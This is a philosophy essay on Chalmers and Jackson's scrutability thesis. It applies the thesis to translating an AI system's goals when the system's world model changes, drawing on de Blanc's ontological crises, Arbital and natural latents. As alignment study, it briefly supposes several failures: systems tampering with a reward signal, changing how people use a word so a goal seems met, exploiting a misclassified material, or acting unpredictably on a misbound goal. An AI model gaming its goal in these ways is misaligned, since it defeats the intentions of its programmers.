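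Chalmers and Jackson relativise the a priori to the speaker. In their example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, so he could know a priori that if a certain planet was disturbing it, that planet was Neptune. His wife knew only that Neptune was the object her husband was looking for. She could not know his conditional a priori, but she could work out which planet was Neptune from a description that included his intentions. On this view, the two ideal reasoners could each have their own a priori conditional for "water".

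An externalist will find this unsatisfying, because Ann and a chemist seem to mean the same thing by "water" even if they would react differently to MIX. Relativising the a priori keeps each speaker's conditional a priori for that speaker, but it leaves less reason to think that the conditionals explain what the word means. Chalmers and Jackson also avoid the problem of community in their main argument by stipulating that speakers do not defer to anyone. They say that nothing important would change if the community had only one speaker, which an externalist would dispute. Chalmers acknowledges in his slides that scrutability may be in tension with many causal theories of content, which explain what a thought is about by what causes it.

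### From particles to lakes

So far Ann has worked from a description of MIX in convenient terms, such as "lake", "tap" and "half H₂O". If the description listed only particles and their positions, she would first have to find the lakes. Elpidorou argues that Chalmers and Jackson need her to be able to do this. He calls their assumption the *Conceptual Competence Principle*: given any complete microphysical description of a world, a subject who has a macroscopic concept and is competent with it can determine a priori what the concept applies to.

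Elpidorou argues that Chalmers and Jackson face a dilemma. If they do not assume the principle, they have not shown how anyone could infer facts about water from facts about particles. If they do assume it, they must either find evidence for it or show that it is part of what competence means. Ordinary speakers provide no evidence for it, since they understand "water" but cannot apply it to a list of particles.

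Elpidorou thinks the principle cannot be part of competence because Ann would also need *bridge principles*, such as that molecules arranged in a certain way form a clear liquid. If knowing these principles were part of having the concept of water, most people who use the word would not have the concept. A competent speaker's ability to deduce truths about water would also be trivial, since competence would already include the chemistry. Adding the principles to P would make the deduction trivial too. The remaining option is for an ideal reasoner to work them out from the base.

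Elpidorou reports two answers that Chalmers gave in 2010 to the charge of triviality. The first is that the reasoner may only need to *believe* certain hypotheses about microstructure, without knowing them. Elpidorou objects that mere belief cannot justify the conclusion. The second is that empirical knowledge may have only an enabling role, as when someone needs experience to understand "red sensation" but can then see a priori that no red sensation is a number. Elpidorou replies that knowing what water is made of supplies a step of the deduction, which is more than helping the reasoner understand the question.

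Chalmers and Jackson deny that the reasoner needs explicit bridge principles. They point out that readers of Gettier's story need no principle connecting "know" to the story's other words in order to tell that Smith lacks knowledge. But as Elpidorou notes, the story uses words like "believes" and "infers", which are on the same level as "knows". He compares a microphysical description to a list of pixels. The list determines a picture, but someone who has the list may still not know what the picture shows.

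His objection is weaker against the step from microphysics to large-scale physics. Elpidorou claims that the reasoner cannot use density to find macroscopic systems, because measuring a system's density requires already knowing where the system is. This is true of the density of a particular object, but a reasoner can calculate the density of *any* region *R* with volume *V*(*R*):

$$\rho(R) = \frac{1}{V(R)} \sum_{i \text{ in } R} m_i$$

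The reasoner can find the mass of any region, whether or not it is an object, by adding the masses of the particles in it and correcting for binding energy where this matters. By doing this everywhere, the reasoner would find surfaces where the density drops from about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre to just over 1, some of which are the surfaces of lakes. Elpidorou could still ask how the reasoner knows which of these boundaries belong to objects, but Ann may not need to know this to find out what fills a region.

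Elpidorou points out that Chalmers's larger base of 2012 gives the reasoner the very step Elpidorou was challenging. He also questions whether a complete physics would automatically include the missing principles. A theory can be *thorough*, describing everything there is in microphysical terms, without being *comprehensive*, which would also require enough information to get a reasoner from one level to the other.

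These are good objections to a microphysical base. But with a base like PQTI, Ann can consider the mixed lakes in nearly everyday terms, as she could the water in her glass. Elpidorou's argument then gives her no special reason for doubt, though it also doesn't settle which precedent to follow.

### How much the Gettier case can support

The main evidence that people can apply a concept a priori without a definition is still the Gettier case. Polger is not convinced that this case is an example of it. Polger sees two ways to respond to the failure of definitions:

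- Definitions fail, but the Gettier judgement is a priori, so a priori scrutability does not need definitions.
- Definitions fail, and a priori scrutability does need them, so the Gettier judgement is not a priori.

Chalmers gives the first response, and Polger is inclined to give the second. Polger admits that he doesn't have his own account of how people judge such cases, but he thinks several explanations are possible. For example, readers of Gettier might be theorising informally about knowledge, based on the many cases they have met in life. Ann's judgement about the mixed lakes looks even more like informal theorising, since she reached it by thinking about air, jade and gold.

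Melnyk's *Conceptual and Linguistic Analysis* also attacks the use of hypothetical cases to discover necessary truths a priori. According to Elpidorou, Melnyk had argued earlier that someone can be disposed to apply a concept in a certain way without knowing how they would have applied it if the world had turned out differently. Ann might predict that she would call the mixture "water" but then, after the discovery, reserve the word for H₂O. Chalmers can reply that the thesis concerns what ideal reasoning supports, and that Ann's prediction is only fallible evidence of this. But the more an ideal reasoner's verdict may differ from what people actually say, the less people's verdicts can show about it.

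An earlier paper, Polger's *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, concerns how Chalmers and Jackson use the Gettier case against Block and Stalnaker. Chalmers and Jackson first argue from parity. If the lack of a definition prevented truths about water from following a priori, it would also prevent the verdict on Smith from following a priori, which they consider absurd. They then answer the individual examples. Polger argues that these answers assume the parity argument has already succeeded and beg the question without it.

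This seems too strong, because some of their answers do not depend on Gettier. These include the distinction between what would have been true and what is true if a description is actual, and the argument from elimination. But Polger is right that the argument from parity establishes little about water. At most, it shows that the lack of a definition does not by itself prevent an a priori entailment. It does not show that there is one, and the two cases may differ in other ways.

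Block suggested one such difference in correspondence with Chalmers and Jackson. The clearest a priori entailments connect words within one family, such as "bachelor" and "unmarried man", so perhaps there are none between families. Chalmers and Jackson reply that entailments between families would have extremely long antecedents, so we shouldn't expect familiar examples. This explains the lack of examples, but people who already doubt the entailments will also want a reason to believe they exist.

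Polger also doubts that science needs these entailments. Chalmers holds that reductive explanations in science, which explain something in terms of more basic processes, aim at least tacitly at scrutability. But a chemist explaining why the mixed lakes freeze would look for the forces between the molecules, and would fill any gaps with more causes. Polger sees no benefit in then restating the result as an a priori conditional. If he is right, the thesis loses one of its uses but could still be true.

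### Which versions the objections affect

Conditional scrutability is largely unaffected, because it lets Ann use anything she knows. She may draw on air and jade as precedents, the rules of classification she learned at school, a chemist's knowledge of how molecules form liquids, and what she knows of her community's practices. Inferential scrutability also lets her use this knowledge, but it still has its own difficulty with Fitchian truths.

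Block and Stalnaker object directly to the a priori version. If Ann needs experience to justify how she classifies liquids, her conditional is not a priori, however complete the description is. Elpidorou's objection also applies to this version, but mainly when the base is microphysical. Schroeter challenges the step from the weaker versions to the a priori one. Polger challenges the evidence for the a priori version, which could therefore be true even if those criticisms are correct.

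The a priori thesis about the actual world requires only the conditionals whose antecedent is PQTI. Our lakes contain mostly one compound, so Ann's verdict about them is much easier to reach, and the mixed lakes are not a direct counterexample to the thesis. The generalized version requires a verdict for every scenario in which "water" has a determinate application, including any versions of MIX where it does. Chalmers's theory of meaning depends on the generalized version, so disagreements about strange cases threaten that theory more than they threaten the claim that truths about our own lakes follow from PQTI.

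The conclusive version also requires certainty. If an a priori preference for simplicity only makes one hypothesis more probable than another, Ann's conditional could be a priori without being conclusive. She could be certain only if the description excluded every rival hypothesis and her concept settled how to apply the word.

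## Which version a translation of an AI's goals would need

Ann can leave the question of the mixed lakes open because nothing she does depends on the answer. But if a computer system that has to keep a reservoir full of water found that the liquid was half H₂O and half XYZ, someone would have to decide what it should pump in. Its goal uses the word "water" from its old model of the world, so someone has to decide what would count as achieving that goal in the new one.

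de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. The *ontology* is the system's model of its environment, and the goal is a *utility function*, which gives each state in the model a number for how desirable it is. One of the examples is a system that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the system switches to a quantum model that does not mention atoms, its utility function has nothing to apply to.

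Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the system's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the model changes. But the programmers care about the region of space, and a system whose goal is defined only over a signal may tamper with it.

### A corridor with one square too many

The alternative is to translate the utility function. Let *O*₀ be the old model, *O*₁ the new one and *U* the utility function on *O*₀. If a function φ takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a mixture of several, then the new utility function is

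$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U(\phi(s))$$

In de Blanc's test case, a system believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for a φ that would let each model stand in for the other. If one translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of a step there and translates back, the prediction should be nearly right. The best result of ten runs was approximately

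$$
\phi \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

with a row for each old square and a column for each new one. The last row gives the translated goal, which assigns 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other square, as one would hope.

If the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the second row would assign 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. The system knows exactly where the middle square is, so the 0.5 reflects the old model's lack of a middle square rather than ignorance about the corridor.

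Scrutability is also about getting from a description in one vocabulary to a verdict in another. Chalmers notes that different versions of the thesis matter for different applications, but he doesn't list goal translation as one of them. The matches below between the demands of goal translation and versions of the thesis are therefore inferences from the definitions, which neither Chalmers nor de Blanc makes.

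### Diamonds before and after the nucleus

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI safety wiki Arbital, describes a system with a goal that seems easy to define. The system has to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The system's model treats each carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, so its utility function counts type-6 objects bound to exactly four others. The system then discovers protons and neutrons.

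A sensible system would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, plus electrons, and would keep making diamonds. The article calls the problem of getting a system to do this *utility rebinding*, and reports that nobody had a formula for it.

The article also describes how things could go wrong if the system can consider only hypotheses on which the universe consists of basic atoms. The simplest such hypothesis that fits the evidence for nuclear physics is that a gigantic computer, itself made of basic atoms, is simulating nuclei and feeding the results to the system's camera. The system would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and nobody can tell what it would do to our universe.

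One commenter on the article objects that the problem comes from the toy example, in which programmers write the goal by hand into a fixed model. On this view, whatever process first taught the system what a word refers to could teach it again under the new physics. This is a good objection to hand-written goals, but a system that has learned the concept of diamond must also apply it to cases that did not come up during learning.

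Isotopes are such a case. Arbital's example is whether carbon-14 would count as carbon, but carbon-14 is radioactive and gradually turns into nitrogen, so the stable isotope carbon-13 makes a cleaner test. Carbon-13 has one more neutron than ordinary carbon-12, bonds in almost exactly the same way, and makes up about 1.1 percent of natural carbon. The atomic model did not distinguish the two, so the system now has to determine whether a crystal of carbon-13 is diamond.

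### Models that nobody has accepted yet

Under the plan in de Blanc's paper, programmers define a utility function on one model and have a program translate it to every other model in some family before they switch the system on. Nobody knows at that point which model the system will end up with, so a thesis about what follows from the truths of the actual world is not enough. The plan needs something like generalized scrutability.

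Waiting to translate until the system has a new model would not remove this demand, because the new model may be wrong. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a system's world-model as a pair (*p*, *T*), where *p* gives the probability that a state of the world produces a given observation and *T* gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The world might not behave as the pair implies, for example if a delivery drone's map is mislabelled. A translator therefore has to start from whatever the system believes, whereas Chalmers's theses about the actual world start from base *truths*.

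For example, the system might mistakenly conclude that carbon-13 forms soft grey crystals. The rule "any nucleus with six protons is carbon, and any carbon bonded in this way is diamond" works in our world but fails in this scenario. It would still count the crystals as diamond, though the system's programmers might well say that nothing soft and grey could be diamond. Generalized scrutability would determine separately whether the word "diamond" applies in each scenario where it has a determinate application.

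A translator needs verdicts only for the models that the system might adopt, not for every scenario. This is hard to take advantage of, because nobody can list those models in advance. The system that could think only in basic atoms illustrates the problem with listing too few.

### A system that changes what it describes

The inferential version is a poor fit for a system that acts. To choose between two plans, the system has to work out how much diamond each would produce. It will carry out at most one of them, so it can never learn the complete description of the future the other would have led to. It has to suppose that description, which the conditional and a priori versions allow.

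Investigation can also interfere with the goal. Suppose the system can measure a stone's carbon-13 content only by vaporizing part of the stone. Then "This stone is whole and contains 1.1 percent carbon-13" would be a Fitchian truth, which the inferential version excludes.

Even with conditionals, the translator has to choose carefully which question to ask about each future. Suppose the system could persuade everyone to use the word "diamond" for graphite. If it treated this future as its actual present and asked what "diamond" applied to there, the answer might be graphite. The system would then seem to have made a great deal of diamond, when it had only changed how people used the word.

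Chalmers's theory of meaning has a way to prevent this. He calls the intensions described so far *primary*. A word also has a *secondary intension*, which gives what the word applies to in a merely possible world, once the actual world has fixed its reference. The system should use the primary intension once, to interpret the goal in its new model, and the secondary intension to compare futures. Arbital lists a similar requirement, that the boundaries of a category like diamond should be a matter of historical fact, so that the system's later choices cannot move them.

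### Which old beliefs the translation may use

A conditional translation is much easier than an a priori one because it can draw on anything the programmers know, such as how chemists classify substances. The programmers can also drop beliefs that the new model contradicts. For example, John Dalton, who founded modern atomic theory, held that all atoms of an element weigh the same. Anyone who supposes that carbon-13 exists can drop this belief, at least for carbon.

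Beliefs that the new model doesn't settle are more troublesome. Suppose the model describes nuclei but not the stones in jewellers' shops. The programmers decide that carbon-13 counts because they know those stones contain some. If the system later learned that the stones were pure carbon-12, this reason would no longer hold, but the translated goal would still include carbon-13. Any further translation that started from the translated goal would keep the mistake.

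An a priori translation would avoid this, because the description alone would have to support the verdict. The description would include the isotopes in the jewellers' stones, so a different description could give a different verdict. For the actual world, the verdict seems clear, because the stones people first applied the word to contain both isotopes, and the isotopes form the same kind of crystal.

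However, the programmers may not need the full a priori version. They could list the beliefs the translation relies on and, if the system gives up one of them, redo the translation from the original goal. This method resembles frontloading but has a practical aim. It protects the goal only against changes in beliefs that the programmers noticed they were using.

Sometimes the old belief is part of the goal itself. Suppose the programmers had followed Dalton and defined carbon as atoms with exactly the weight of carbon-12. An atom would then count only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12. In natural diamond, the share of atoms that met this condition would be

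$$0.989^5 \approx 0.946$$

The system would count about 5 percent of every natural diamond as something else, and would have a reason to take the stones apart and rebuild them without carbon-13.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* illustrates this kind of case with heat. Suppose people valued warmth, came to believe that warmth was caloric fluid, and then adopted the explicit view that caloric fluid was what was valuable. When scientists discover that heat is molecular motion, these people could stop valuing warmth, or look for whatever is most like caloric fluid, perhaps electricity. The article instead favours going back to the original feeling about warmth and attaching it to molecular motion. On this view, if something turns out to consist of certain parts, people should by default value those parts, arranged in that way, as they valued the whole. The programmers could similarly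 go back to the stones they had in mind before they wrote a definition.

The article presents this as a claim about what people *should* do, and doesn't settle how far back they should go. For example, a person might want to keep a belief in private property that grew out of true beliefs about economics. No version of scrutability settles this either, because scrutability concerns what follows from a description, and the choice of what to preserve depends on what people want. Goals that use words like "good" or "fair" also require judgments about evaluative truths, which the arguments that ordinary truths are scrutable do not cover.

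### How sure the translator has to be

A system can act under uncertainty, so a translation does not always need the conclusive version. But doubts about a word can change what the system does. Let *p* be its credence that carbon-13 counts. If *p* is less than 1, it has to consider the reading on which only carbon-12 counts. It could leave the isotopes mixed, or separate them and make two sorts of crystal. The expected share of its carbon that counts as diamond is then

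$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mixed:}\quad & p + 0.946\,(1-p)\\
\text{separated:}\quad & 0.989 + 0.011\,p
\end{aligned}
$$

If *p* is 0.9, these come to about 0.995 and 0.999. The two are equal only if *p* is 1, so unless the system is certain, it will separate the isotopes whenever this takes little enough effort. The programmers might be surprised by this, though it would do little harm.

Errors matter more when a system searches for the easiest way to achieve its goal. Suppose a translated rule for identifying diamond correctly classifies 99 materials out of 100, but counts one easily made glass as diamond. The system could then make only that glass, and the rule would be wrong about everything the system made. So an ordinary level of confidence may be enough for a typical case, but the translator needs to be much surer about the cases that a search is likely to find.

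When two readings would lead to different plans, Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of averaging over the readings. The system then has to identify its programmers in the new model. If its old model described them as made of basic atoms, it may conclude that it has no programmers.

### Concepts that carry over without a small vocabulary

Each of Chalmers's theses requires a compact base, one that uses only a few families of words. Translating a goal does not require this, as long as the new model determines how the goal's terms apply. The model may describe crystals, markets and weather in hundreds of separate vocabularies, and translation is easier if one of its categories already matches the old word "diamond".

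| Demand on the translation | Version that meets it | What a compact base would add |
|---|---|---|
| It works for models that nobody has accepted, including false ones | Generalized | A fixed list of words in which programmers could prepare for every model |
| It works for futures that the system may prevent | Conditional or a priori | Nothing |
| It survives changes in old beliefs | A priori, or conditional with a record of the beliefs used | Fewer kinds of evidence to write down |
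| It is safe to act on | Ordinary in typical cases, close to conclusive where a search may exploit errors | Nothing |

None of the four demands strictly requires compactness. Compactness would help most with the first, because programmers cannot prepare for a vocabulary they have never seen. There may be less reason to tie goals to physics than the diamond example suggests. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against the common assumption that a rational agent's preferences are a function of complete physical configurations of the universe.

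Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take an approach that needs no base at all. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, called *latents*. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. Each agent's latent must fully explain the connection between the two observables, so that once the latent is known, neither observable carries further information about the other. Given this, Alice has her guarantee exactly when she could also work out Λ from either observable alone:

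$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. Either of two distant parts of the gas is enough to infer the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one part provide almost no further information about those in the other.

If each observable alone determines Λ, then the two observables share the information in Λ. All the information they share has to go through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Λ too. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since either trivially explains the connection between them. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each observable must determine Λ.

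The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. The second batch nearly always agrees with the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines which side comes up more often to within about 0.12 bits.

For goal translation, Alice's model could be the old one and Bob's the new one. The theorem covers any new model that makes the same predictions about the two observables and explains their connection, so it meets a version of the generalized demand without a list of possible models. It does not cover a new model that makes different predictions about those observables, and natural latents do not always exist. The theorem also guarantees only that a function exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents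 still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The theorem would not settle the case of carbon-13. If the two observables are the two halves of a natural diamond, each half reveals both the crystal structure and the share of carbon-13, so a natural latent for the pair would have to include both. Both would carry over to the new model, but the theorem does not indicate whether the goal was about the structure alone.

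### What no version supplies

A translator needs to know what an AI's goal is before translating it, and a goal acquired through training may not be written down anywhere. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system would list what an AI believes and wants, such as the goal of winning a game of chess. Researchers have trained programs to read the positions of pieces on a board from a network's internal activity. But as Chalmers notes, it isn't obvious how to extend this method from belief-like states to goals, and nobody has a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content.

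He also considers the problem that a state's content may depend on the system's surroundings. An interpreter could often replace "water" with a description like "the clear liquid around here" and lose little of the explanation. This would suit goal translation because the description does not mention H₂O, so it can still apply after the system's theory of chemistry changes. But "here" is an indexical, so the system would have to locate itself in its new model. Some of the goal may also lie outside the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the environment partly defines an agent's goal, as when a mouse heads for cheese without representing the goal in full.

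The theses also assume an ideal reasoner. The corridor required a matrix of only 20 numbers, but a model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so a matrix between two such models would have about 10¹⁸ entries. The paper on the corridor calls the method intractable for large models. *The Nature of Epistemic Space* allows for less idealized notions of what a reasoner can rule out, which might suit a real system better. At the most permissive extreme, however, even contradictions count as possible, and a sentence's intension shows nothing about how the sentence relates to others. A translation needs a reasoner that can be built in practice and can still rule out most wrong answers.

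Nor does any real system have a complete description of the world. A model of an aeroplane may include the shape of its wings without their atoms. From a partial description *D*, the best that the system can do is to average over the complete scenarios *w* that might be actual:

$$cr(S \mid D) = \sum_w cr(w \mid D)\; cr(S \mid w)$$

Scrutability concerns the last term, the verdict on *S* in a fully described scenario. It does not determine the weights cr(*w*|*D*), which depend on evidence. Arbital adds that a system is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. The system would still describe the same world, but its programmers would no longer know which numbers stood for carbon. A scrutability thesis, however, assumes that the reasoner already understands the sentences in the base.

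Some goals concern experience. Suppose a hospital's AI system has to keep patients free of pain, but its model contains only bodies, drugs and nerve signals. Chalmers denies that truths about pain follow from physics. If he is right, the model lacks the equivalent of Q. The hospital could add the regularities that connect brain states with pain, but scientists do not yet have a full set of them. Chalmers similarly argues that logging an AI system's own consciousness would require scientific theories as well as interpretation.

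A goal such as "no one is harmed" requires both a that's-all clause and a judgment about what counts as harm. Suppose a system has to make sure a building is empty before demolishing it. Its sensors have found no one, so its model lists no one, but the model is consistent with a person being asleep behind a wall. Chalmers's clause T would be false of this model, because many positive truths do not follow from it. The system needs a narrower clause, such as "Everyone in the building is on the list," which is an ordinary empirical claim that somebody has to check. Many databases treat whatever they do not record as false. That assumption is convenient for train bookings, but it could kill someone if the demolition system relied on it.

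Chalmers's arguments concern normal adult human speakers. If programmers wrote the goal in English, the arguments at least cover the people who wrote it, and the system only has to work out what their words apply to. A goal that training produced inside a network may use concepts that no human has. Chalmers accepts that an AI's psychology may be quite unlike a human's, although he expects the AI to act roughly as its beliefs and desires would suggest. Wentworth and Lorell point out that researchers find many human-like concepts in neural networks, which is some evidence that concepts converge. But even if a network's concept of diamond matches ours for every diamond in its training data, the two may still differ on whether diamond can be made of carbon-13.
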